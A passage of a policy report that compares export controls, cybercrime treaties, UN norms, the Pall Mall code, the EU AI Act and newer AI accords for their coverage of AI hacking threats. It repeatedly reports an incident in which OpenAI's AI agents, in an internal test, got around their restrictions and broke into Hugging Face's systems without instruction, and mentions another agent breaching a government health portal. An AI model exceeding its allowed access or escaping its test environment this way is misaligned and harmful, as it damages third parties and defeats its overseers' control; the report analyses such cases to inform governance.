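Kommersant reports that China's representative criticised Western countries for wanting to discuss the most capable AI models "in a narrow circle", although the models can be used both to carry out cyberattacks and to defend against them. He wanted talks that included everyone concerned. He also accused an unnamed state, evidently the United States, of building AI into its plans for offensive cyber operations and hiring technology companies to take part in them.

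Russia proposed four threats for discussion: the militarisation of the private sector, the offensive use of information technology, hidden harmful functions in products, and satellite internet systems in low orbit. AI was not on the list, but the first threat could still involve AI companies, since Russia complained that large technology firms present themselves as neutral while working for their countries' armed forces and spies. The American delegate said the threats came from particular countries, and named Iran.

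The deepest disagreement was over whether new rules should be binding. Russia has promoted a treaty on information security since 2011 and wants legally binding rules, as do several other countries. Most Western states, led by the United States, want the norms to stay voluntary. Because decisions need consensus, each camp can block the other, and any early text on AI from this body is likely to be voluntary and fairly general. States on both sides blocked some non-governmental organisations from taking part. In the autumn, El Salvador was to present a resolution on the plenary to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security.

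### The Pall Mall code for states

Britain and France avoided this deadlock by starting the Pall Mall Process with a smaller group in London in February 2024. By late April 2025, 25 states supported *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), and two more had joined by July 2026. The code restates several of the UN norms, including those on territory, malicious tools and vulnerabilities, and applies them to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. It does not cover tools that governments build for themselves.

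The code has four principles. Under *accountability*, supporters commit to apply export controls to hacking tools where they can, and to consider the risk of repression when deciding on licences. They also plan to look at barring irresponsible sellers from government contracts, and to identify penalties, such as travel bans, for people who profit from abuse. Under *precision*, governments should limit their own use of the tools to necessary and lawful purposes, such as defence and investigating serious crime.

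Under *oversight*, officials should record who authorised each use, and a court, parliament or other independent body should be able to review that use. *Transparency* includes a process for deciding what to do with newly discovered vulnerabilities. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the code does not require governments to tell a software company when they buy or exploit a zero-day flaw in its product, and it does not ban the purchase of high-risk spyware.

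Much of the code's wording is cautious. Of its 47 practices, 17 consist of "exploring" opportunities to do something, such as updating export control regimes to cover hacking tools properly. Updating those regimes is probably the most direct route from the code to binding law.

The code warns that AI is likely to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor and regulate, though it may also help defenders. None of the practices is specifically about AI, but one fits the Hugging Face incident well. It calls on states to encourage companies that develop intrusion tools to maintain a "robust ICT security perimeter", so that the tools don't spread by accident.

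### The guidelines for industry

The Process held its third conference in November 2026, with representatives from 43 countries. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments endorsed the first guidelines for companies on 11 November. The Greek news report *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* (Dnews) lists them as Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Fifteen supporters of the 2025 code did not sign, including Greece and Hungary, which have both had serious spyware scandals. Their reasons remain unclear.

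Governments endorsed the guidelines, but the recommendations are for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Dnews reports that they also cover brokers and resellers. Including resellers matters because they have helped spyware companies hide their final customers, as the history of Wassenaar's controls showed.

A seller should find out who a customer is, who ultimately owns it, and how likely it is to use the product for illegal surveillance or human rights abuses. Contracts should stop the customer from reselling the tool or passing it on without approval. The seller should also build in technical safeguards, such as encryption, other access controls, and continuous checks on who can use the tool (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

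After the sale, the company should monitor how customers use the product, investigate complaints and report possible crimes to the authorities. It should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. For example, if journalists found a company's spyware on an opposition leader's phone, the company should cut off the police force responsible without waiting for a court ruling. The company need only "consider" a remedy for victims of human rights abuses.

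### Would an AI developer have to follow them?

The guidelines matter little to AI companies if the Process's definition of a hacking tool doesn't cover their products. *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), the founding declaration published by the British government, gives a working definition of commercial cyber intrusion capabilities that includes tools and services from "cyber intrusion companies" and "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies".

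A developer that sells hosted access to a model able to find flaws and write exploits is probably not a cyber intrusion company. Such a company offers off-the-shelf products or services for getting into computers or interfering with them, while the developer sells a general-purpose model. The second half of the definition fits better. It doesn't depend on what the developer meant the model to do, unlike the "specially designed" test in export controls. It also doesn't matter that the customer never receives a copy, since the declaration expressly includes capabilities that a company provides as a service.

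The argument then depends on the meaning of "similar" and "high-end". The Astra models broke into AISI's best-protected test network, which looks like a high-end capability, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Ordinary customers get a model that refuses many hacking requests. The developer could also point out that the declaration's definition of hacking as a service excludes consensual security testing, and that its definition of the exploit market excludes payments for defensive research. Those exclusions would help a company that gives a less restricted model only to defenders.

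The definitions are illustrative and not binding, so they don't settle whether AI developers are covered. A developer that sold governments a version with relaxed safeguards for offensive operations would very likely be covered, while one that runs a public chatbot with strong safeguards probably would not, even if criminals sometimes got round them. The British and French foreign ministries said that the guidelines should bring clarity to businesses operating "peripherally" to the industry as well as within it, which gives officials some room to include AI developers that fall between these two cases.

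A hosted AI service could monitor customers and cut them off more easily than a spyware company can, but vetting them would be harder. Anthropic could check the small number of organisations that used Mythos 5, but no company could investigate the owners and human rights record of every chatbot subscriber. The limits on resale would also be difficult to apply, because many firms build a developer's model into products they sell to others. A sensible version of the guidelines for AI would probably require full checks only for customers who want fewer safeguards.

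### Does the process make spyware normal?

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, believes that it does. She argues that governments have moved from denying they use these tools to embracing them, and that the process anticipates still more use (reported in Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). She also thinks the code is too vague about what human rights law requires and about what happens when domestic law allows something that international law forbids.

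Some participants told Martin that Britain and France were trying to restrict other countries' access to hacking tools while promoting their own spyware industries. Some critics also fear that NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, could use the process to repair its reputation and soften the effect of sanctions.

The organisers answer that many countries rely on these tools against serious crime and threats to national security, an argument that Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion* also sets out. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies that are under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating states. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools. Spyware was therefore already common before the code was drafted, which weakens the charge that the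 process made it normal. This doesn't answer Ní Aoláin's complaint about vagueness, because a government that abuses spyware can support the code and claim that its own use is responsible.

The lack of penalties is the more serious problem. The code has no procedure for supporters that ignore it, and Alexandra Paulus of the German research institute SWP told Panagiotopoulos that without one it becomes "a mere declaration of intent". She doubts that governments would accept such a procedure, since many see these tools as important to their security. Companies face no penalty under the guidelines either. The digital rights group Access Now asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a seller disable its product remotely, but did not get them. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) recommends that states work towards a binding and enforceable framework.

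The French foreign ministry replied that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code", because states have given their word in front of their peers, their industries and their citizens. That argument is weak by itself, but governments also buy these tools and license their export, so they can refuse to deal with companies that ignore the guidelines. This pressure could work on AI developers too, many of which want government contracts. But a government that depends on a developer's best model may be reluctant to stop using it.

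Nobody can yet tell how well these efforts work. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but have no clear way to track or report them. France and Britain run quarterly workshops for the code's supporters and say they plan to measure its effects. Drafting the code has had a small but real effect. Paulus credits it with starting debates inside governments that had not taken place before.

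Israel and India, where many hacking companies are based, do not take part in the process, which limits what it could achieve even if every supporter complied. The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* found that participants in 2025 were worried about whether the industry would cooperate. AI was a main topic at the November conference, and the French ministry said work would continue on the questions AI raises.

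### What the promises mean for the four AI cases

Neither a developer nor its government breaks a promise if the developer copies a general model's private weights to its own data centre abroad. But the UN norm on malicious tools and the Pall Mall code both give the government a reason to insist that the data centre is secure. If the developer sold a foreign police force the weights of a model tuned for hacking, it should vet the buyer and forbid resale, as a spyware company should.

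*Remote access* fits the guidelines better than export controls, because a hosted model is a service and the developer keeps control of it. It is hard to decide, though, which models are "similar" to hacking tools. A developer that ignored the guidelines would risk little beyond losing government customers.

Most of the code's duties do not apply in practice to *open release*, because someone who publishes weights for free has no customers to vet or sales to halt, and may not count as part of a commercial market at all. But the code defines proliferation as the "uncontrolled dissemination" of these capabilities in a way that greatly widens access, which would fairly describe publishing a very capable hacking model. China, home to DeepSeek, does not support the code, but like every UN member it has committed to the norm on malicious tools.

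Unlike export controls and cybercrime treaties, the norm on territory creates an expectation that the agent's home state will help to stop an *uninstructed attack*. The state can ignore that expectation without breaking any binding rule, unless it accepts that the Corfu Channel duty applies online. The expectation also begins only when the government knows about the attack, which may be after the agents have finished.

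## What do the agreements made for AI add?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report attacks by their AI agents, which the older rules do not. The Council of Europe has also drafted a treaty on AI, and governments have made several non-binding arrangements since 2023. One of these, an accord that six American companies signed in September 2026, directly calls for developers to prevent attacks that nobody instructed their AI to carry out.

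### The EU's duties for the largest models

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, such as documenting how they built it. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule on weights. This threshold is only a rough guide to danger. Meta's Llama 3.1 is well above it, but DeepSeek's V3, which is below it, did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users, and a developer can contest the presumption for a model above it.

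A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it must assess four risks in particular: offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have two days to make a first report if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.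 Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, so a fine by December 2026 would have been very quick. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

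The Act comes closer than any other agreement made for AI to treating a dangerous model as something to control. But it is not a licensing system, because a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission steps in afterwards if it thinks the developer has handled the risks badly.

### Why a European law binds American developers

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company in San Francisco has to comply if it sells access to customers in Lyon, just as a foreign toymaker has to meet European safety rules. The Act's introductory text counts offering online access or free downloads as placing a model on the market. Export lawyers disagree about whether remote use sends anything across a border, but the answer hardly affects whether the Act applies.

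Developers can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from people and companies based in the EU, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Most large developers would lose too many customers to do this with their main products. Since they seldom train a separate model for Europe, people elsewhere probably benefit from some of the testing too.

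The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from much of the paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention was the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, ratify it. By autumn 2025, more than a dozen countries and the EU had signed, but none had ratified.

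The convention would bind states rather than developers. Each party must ensure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have a procedure for identifying and reducing risks to all three. It must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, the party can apply the same principles or deal with the risks in some other way. Parties must consider whether to suspend or ban particular uses of AI, but they don't have to ban any.

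The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents took only limited private data from Hugging Face, but a similar test that shut down a hospital would almost certainly lose the exemption.

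The convention does not treat models as dangerous items. It has no list, no threshold and no rule on moving model weights, and no international court enforces it. The United States signed under President Biden, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", so American ratification looks unlikely for now.

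### UN bodies and summits

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are part of the UN's separate work on AI, which some delegations did not want the cyber talks in New York to duplicate. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

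The panel summarises research once a year and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was to present its first report, and the second for New York in 2027. Each Dialogue ends with a summary by the co-chairs rather than negotiated duties. The panel and the Dialogue must also exclude military AI, which makes it awkward for them to discuss hacking by states.

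The AI summits have produced more specific promises. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the next year, 16 companies, but not DeepSeek, promised to publish the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, and nobody can penalise a company for changing it.

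Later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risks. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, endorsed by more than 80 countries and international organisations, deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The summits' most useful results may be the institutions that grew out of them. Britain announced AISI at the time of the Bletchley meeting. The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which an international group of experts reviewed the evidence in January 2025 and again in February 2026.

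### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about the AI models that companies are building now. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of the same day directed the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and called for officials to propose a federal definition within 60 days. American texts from this period therefore often use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so a promise that uses the term is not necessarily limited to models cleverer than people.

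Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor will then assess it, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

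The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the most relevant promise, which is that the companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" and will monitor the models during both training and deployment. The quoted behavior matches the attack on Hugging Face well, and neither the export control lists nor the cybercrime treaties contain a similar promise.

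The accord is hard to enforce. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a standard testing method, as Business Standard points out, so each company can choose who checks it. The reports go to the company's own board, and the four layers don't include publishing them or sending them to the government.

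The accord may still have some effect. It says it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law, and legislators could start from commitments the companies have already accepted. American consumer law might also allow a case against a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them. The accord does nothing about DeepSeek or any other foreign developer.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

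American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024 that went badly. According to participants interviewed for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

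China and the US held the first round of a new dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI".

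The channel could help prevent late warnings, but its details are vague. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

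Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, OpenAI's intrusion would have met Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's.

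Triolo adds that each government would first need a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would also have to be candid about their own companies. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), although OpenAI had already said that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Other countries are not part of the channel. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A warning to China would not have helped Australia.

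Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This overlaps with the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But VOA notes that the agreement appears in no written statement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a broader and vaguer account in which Xi spoke of working together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

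Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear what, if anything, that round produced. A senior Chinese diplomat in Washington set out priorities for the relationship on 3 December. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, covering the remarks in *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*, mentioned no result from AI talks but said Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

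Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Even so, the two governments now accept that they may need to warn each other about AI, although they agree on very little about it.

### The four cases, and models that stay inside the company

None of these agreements requires permission for a *weights transfer*. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to protect those models from theft, but a company can copy its weights from California to its own data centre in Norway if it keeps them secure.

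The Act does the most to control *remote access*. A developer that offers a large model to Europeans must look for ways customers could misuse it and reduce the risk. The Act also applies to *open release*, which export controls and the Pall Mall guidelines barely cover. The developer must assess the risks of publishing the weights, and the Commission could order it to take them down, but that would not recall copies people had already downloaded.

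The new agreements add most to the older rules in the case of an *uninstructed attack*. The accord calls on companies to prevent such attacks, the Act's code requires developers to plan for loss of control and report serious breaches, and either government could use the US–China channel to warn the other. But the accord and the channel are voluntary, and the Act is weakest before a model goes on sale.

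That weakness matters because a company can use a very capable model for months, or indefinitely, without releasing it. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. The AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, though the Commission's guidelines say that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk begins with the main training run. These positions are compatible if the company later sells the model in Europe, but a company that never intends to sell it there may have no duties under the Act.

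The Act's introductory text also says that a model used only for internal work does not count as on the market if the work is not essential to a product for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used a private model to write the code for its public chatbot might not meet the first condition. A company whose AI agents broke into a French hospital's computers would probably not meet the second, but this would apply only after the break-in had happened.

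The Seoul promises apply to developing a model as well as deploying it, and the White House accord covers training, so both formally cover internal models. But the company decides how much risk is too much, and its own board reads the audit. The US–China dialogue may do less, because Bessent spoke of testing models "before their release". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. A rule triggered by release would not cover a model that the company keeps for its own engineers. If such a model attacked a Chinese power station, Washington would have to know about the attack before it could warn Beijing through the new channel, and the accord does not require the company to tell the US government.

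## Which AI threats are left uncovered, and why?

Existing rules handle the uninstructed attack worst of the four test cases. Only the White House accord, which is voluntary, addresses it directly. In the table, "partly" means an instrument applies to only some versions of a case or deals with only part of the problem.

| Instrument | Weights transfer | Remote access | Open release | Uninstructed attack |
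|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control regimes | Partly: models tuned for listed uses | Not covered, apart from some answers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cybercrime treaties | Partly: if the sender intends crime | Partly: criminal users and sellers | Partly: if the publisher intends crime | Not covered |
| UN norms (voluntary) | Partly: malicious tools | Partly: attacks the state knows about | Partly: malicious tools | Partly: once the state knows |
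| Pall Mall code and guidelines (voluntary) | Partly: models sold for hacking | Partly: high-end hacking services | Mostly not covered | Partly: advice on containment |
| EU AI Act | Partly: protection from theft | Covered for the largest models | Covered until release | Partly: weak before a model goes on sale |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not covered | Partly: monitoring | Not covered | Covered |
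| US–China incident channel | Not covered | Partly: possible warnings | Not covered | Partly: possible warnings |

The AI Act is the only binding instrument that fully covers any of the cases, and only for models on the EU market. The other binding rules work best when somebody knowingly supplies a harmful program to somebody else. But people can use AI to do serious harm without receiving a program, and an AI agent can cause such harm without anyone intending it.

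### Nothing has to cross a border

When a user in Shanghai queries a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia, so an export office usually has nothing to license.

The same problem arises with computing power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from an American think tank, cites reports suggesting that Chinese users are renting the equivalent of about 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips through cloud services. That would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60% without any chips entering the country. The American rule of November 2026 limits such rentals by controlling the chips, but it does not restrict most use of hosted models.

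American legislators broadly agree that renting computing power is a loophole. The House passed its remote access bill by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Legislators agree less about whether the loophole includes access to AI models. IAPS finds that the House text appears broad enough to cover software that runs on a provider's servers, including hosted models. The Senate text covers only the renting of basic computing infrastructure. Under the Senate's version, a foreign company might need a licence to train its own model on American chips, but not to use an already trained American model.

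A company that uses a model only on its own premises doesn't export anything. OpenAI had not sent its models to anyone before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and both companies are American. If the weights had been on the American control list, OpenAI would have needed licences for some of its foreign engineers. The licensing officer would have checked the engineers' nationalities, but would not normally have checked whether OpenAI had properly sealed its test network.

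### Nobody meant to do it

The cybercrime treaties require intent for good reasons. Without that requirement, a researcher could go to prison because a criminal misused her testing tool. Until recently, the requirement also excluded few serious attacks, because a program that broke into dozens of servers nearly always came from someone who intended the break-in.

Even the conviction for the best-known accident of the early internet depended on intent. In 1988, an American student called Robert Morris released a program that was supposed to spread quietly from computer to computer, but it crashed thousands of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter the computers without permission, even though he had not meant to cause damage. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's staff did not intend to cause damage or to enter computers without permission.

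This leaves a wide range of cases between a deliberate break-in and a blameless accident, such as a developer that runs a risky test after seeing its agents get around their restrictions. The treaties allow governments to punish such a developer but do not require them to.

### Published models are exempt on purpose

The United States also has a constitutional reason to exempt published software. Harvard Law Review describes the American exemption as an expression of First Amendment values, which protect free speech. The main American sanctions statute has a similar limit that bars controls on "informational materials". Legion LegalTech argued in its abandoned lawsuit over Fable that this limit protected even a hosted model.

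If Wassenaar's members removed the exemption for model weights, the United States might therefore face a constitutional challenge when it tried to apply the change. The outcome would be hard to predict because weights are information but also work as a machine, and courts have rarely had to decide which matters more.

### No inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants to check what governments have declared. None of the instruments in the table provides for similar inspections. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its work in 2025, members exchange information about transfers and share experience of licensing and enforcement, so they learn mainly what other members choose to tell them. The European Commission comes closest because it can test a model itself, but it has power only over developers that sell in the EU.

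Governments therefore depend heavily on companies to notice and report problems, as they did in the Hugging Face case. This may work even less well for exports, since some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters, SIPRI warns.

Inspectors would also find model weights much harder to track than chemicals. At one byte each, the weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but could hardly prove that nobody had copied the weights.

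### Who has joined what

The next table covers seven countries that develop AI models. Its data on the Budapest Convention come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), which counted 82 parties in June. Signatures of the UN cybercrime convention come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, and those of the AI treaty come from the same database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

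| Country | Wassenaar Arrangement | Budapest Convention | UN cybercrime convention | Council of Europe AI convention | Pall Mall company guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Party | Not signed | Signed | Endorsed |
| China | Not a member | Not a party | Signed | Not signed | Not endorsed |
| Britain | Member | Party | Signed | Signed | Endorsed |
| France | Member | Party | Signed | Through the EU | Endorsed |
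| Canada | Member | Party | Signed | Signed | Not endorsed |
| Japan | Member | Party | Not signed by 1 September 2026 | Signed | Endorsed |
| South Korea | Member | Invited to join | Not signed by 1 September 2026 | Not signed | Not endorsed |

None of these includes both the United States and China. The two countries do share the UN norms and the new incident channel, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its lists have little to do with AI hacking.

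China is not a member of Wassenaar, so it has no vote on the lists and has not promised to apply them. If the members listed a type of AI model, a German developer would need a licence to sell the model's weights to a company in Brazil, while a Chinese developer would need one only if Beijing required it. German companies would complain that they were losing sales for nothing, much as American encryption companies did in the 1990s.

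But Chinese membership would not bring DeepSeek's V4-Pro under Wassenaar's controls, because the model's weights are public and the exemption would apply to them in China as it does in Germany. Membership would matter more for private weights. It would also give China a veto in a body where Russia's veto already causes trouble.

If the United States stayed out of the UN convention, the effect would be greater on investigations than on prosecutions. If AI agents running in California hacked a bank in Shanghai, Chinese police could not use either treaty to request the logs, since neither would bind both countries. They would have to rely on the two governments' 2000 legal assistance agreement or on goodwill. The United States would also have no vote in the conference of parties, which could adopt a protocol on AI.

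For now, the United States loses almost nothing by its absence from the UN Cybercrime Convention. The convention still had only three ratifications as of 4 December, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force either. The EU was the first signatory to ratify it, on 15 May 2026. The convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, to which the EU does not belong. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so European developers should notice little change.

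### How far AI moves while a rule is pending

Wassenaar's members finished their 2025 Plenary on 4 December 2025, and the National Law Review gives 20 November 2026 as the date when the changes took effect in the EU. That is 351 days, or about 11.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could usually complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held throughout:

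growth = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(11.5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.5

If a model could handle one-hour tasks when the members agreed on the text, its successors would have handled tasks of five and a half hours by the time exporters had to obey it. Under the institute's older estimate that task length doubles every 8 months, tasks would have become 2.7 times as long. The range for its newer estimate, 4.1 to 5.0 months, gives factors of about 7 and 5.

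The full delay is longer, because the work begins well before the Plenary. If a government had made its proposal in March 2025, the whole process would have taken 20 months, enough time for task length to grow about nineteenfold. It could have taken even longer, since the European Parliament and the Council can each extend the objection period by two months.

These figures are rough. The 4.7-month estimate is already dated, and an AI system that manages tasks five times as long isn't necessarily five times as dangerous. The calculation also assumes that governments would make AI rules as slowly as they made the laser rules, but they might hurry if they were frightened enough. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter only three days after the release of Fable and Mythos, although it was acting alone and against a single company.

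The delay creates a different problem for AI models than for most goods. A threshold set at the level of today's best models will still be useful when it takes effect, but many more models will have passed it, perhaps including ones that people use for everyday programming. Licensing offices could then receive far more applications than they expected.

Open-weight models make the problem worse. The best of them are 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so someone could publish an open model as capable as the best closed model of December 2025 by about July 2026. A control agreed in December 2025 would take effect four months after that. Exporters of the closed model would then need licences, while their customers could download a similar model for free. The lag would have to grow to almost a year for the control to take effect before a comparable open model was available.

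### Is enforcement the real gap?

One could object that most of these gaps matter less than they appear to, because governments already have laws for the serious cases but don't use them. Hacking is a crime almost everywhere. SIPRI notes that export controls already cover AI models destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if no control list mentions AI. Governments can try sanctions to cut a hostile country off from hosted services, and Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services.

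Some AI threats persist partly because existing rules aren't used or enforced. The EU's catch-all control for surveillance tools, for example, seems to have gone unused. Someone who sells a ransomware chatbot is breaking the law in most countries, and is more likely to escape because the police can't find him than because of a gap in the law. The same is true of a contractor that secretly sells a model tuned for writing spyware. New rules would do little to stop either seller.

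The objection is weaker for military and security uses outside weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI finds that states have never agreed which of these uses of AI are risky enough to restrict, so officials have no standard to enforce.

Attacks that no one instructed an AI to carry out are harder for existing rules to cover. Even if every rule had been perfectly enforced in July 2026, and American officials could have seen everything happening on OpenAI's servers, they would have found no unlicensed export, and prosecutors would still have had no defendant who intended the break-in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further than the treaties by punishing some reckless damage, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

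State responsibility, the international law on when a country must answer for a wrong, would not have helped much either. A state answers for its own officials and for people acting on its instructions or under its control, and OpenAI was neither. The result would probably have been different if an army had been running the agents. States are responsible for what their armed forces do even when soldiers exceed their orders, so a government could not easily excuse itself by saying that nobody had told the software to attack. The objection is therefore largely right about agents run by an army.

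National civil law also does better than criminal law. Hugging Face, or in principle a foreign victim, could sue OpenAI for negligence without showing that anyone meant harm. The threat of damages gives developers a reason to be careful. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and a court can only award money afterwards, which may not be enough if the agents have shut down a hospital. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But they have to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

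Better enforcement could still have helped. Officials who knew about the attack on 11 July could have pressed OpenAI to stop it that day, as they should under the UN norm on territory, and the agents might have reached fewer servers. But no international rule required OpenAI to seal its test network before it switched the agents on.

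## How could AI threats be written into these rules?

Governments could add AI models to a control list like any other item, if enough of them agreed on the wording. Suppose British officials decide in early 2027 to ask the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add an entry for models that can break into well-protected networks. The officials have to choose what the entry covers, how to measure danger, whom to exempt, and when governments should grant a licence.

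### Weights, services or both?

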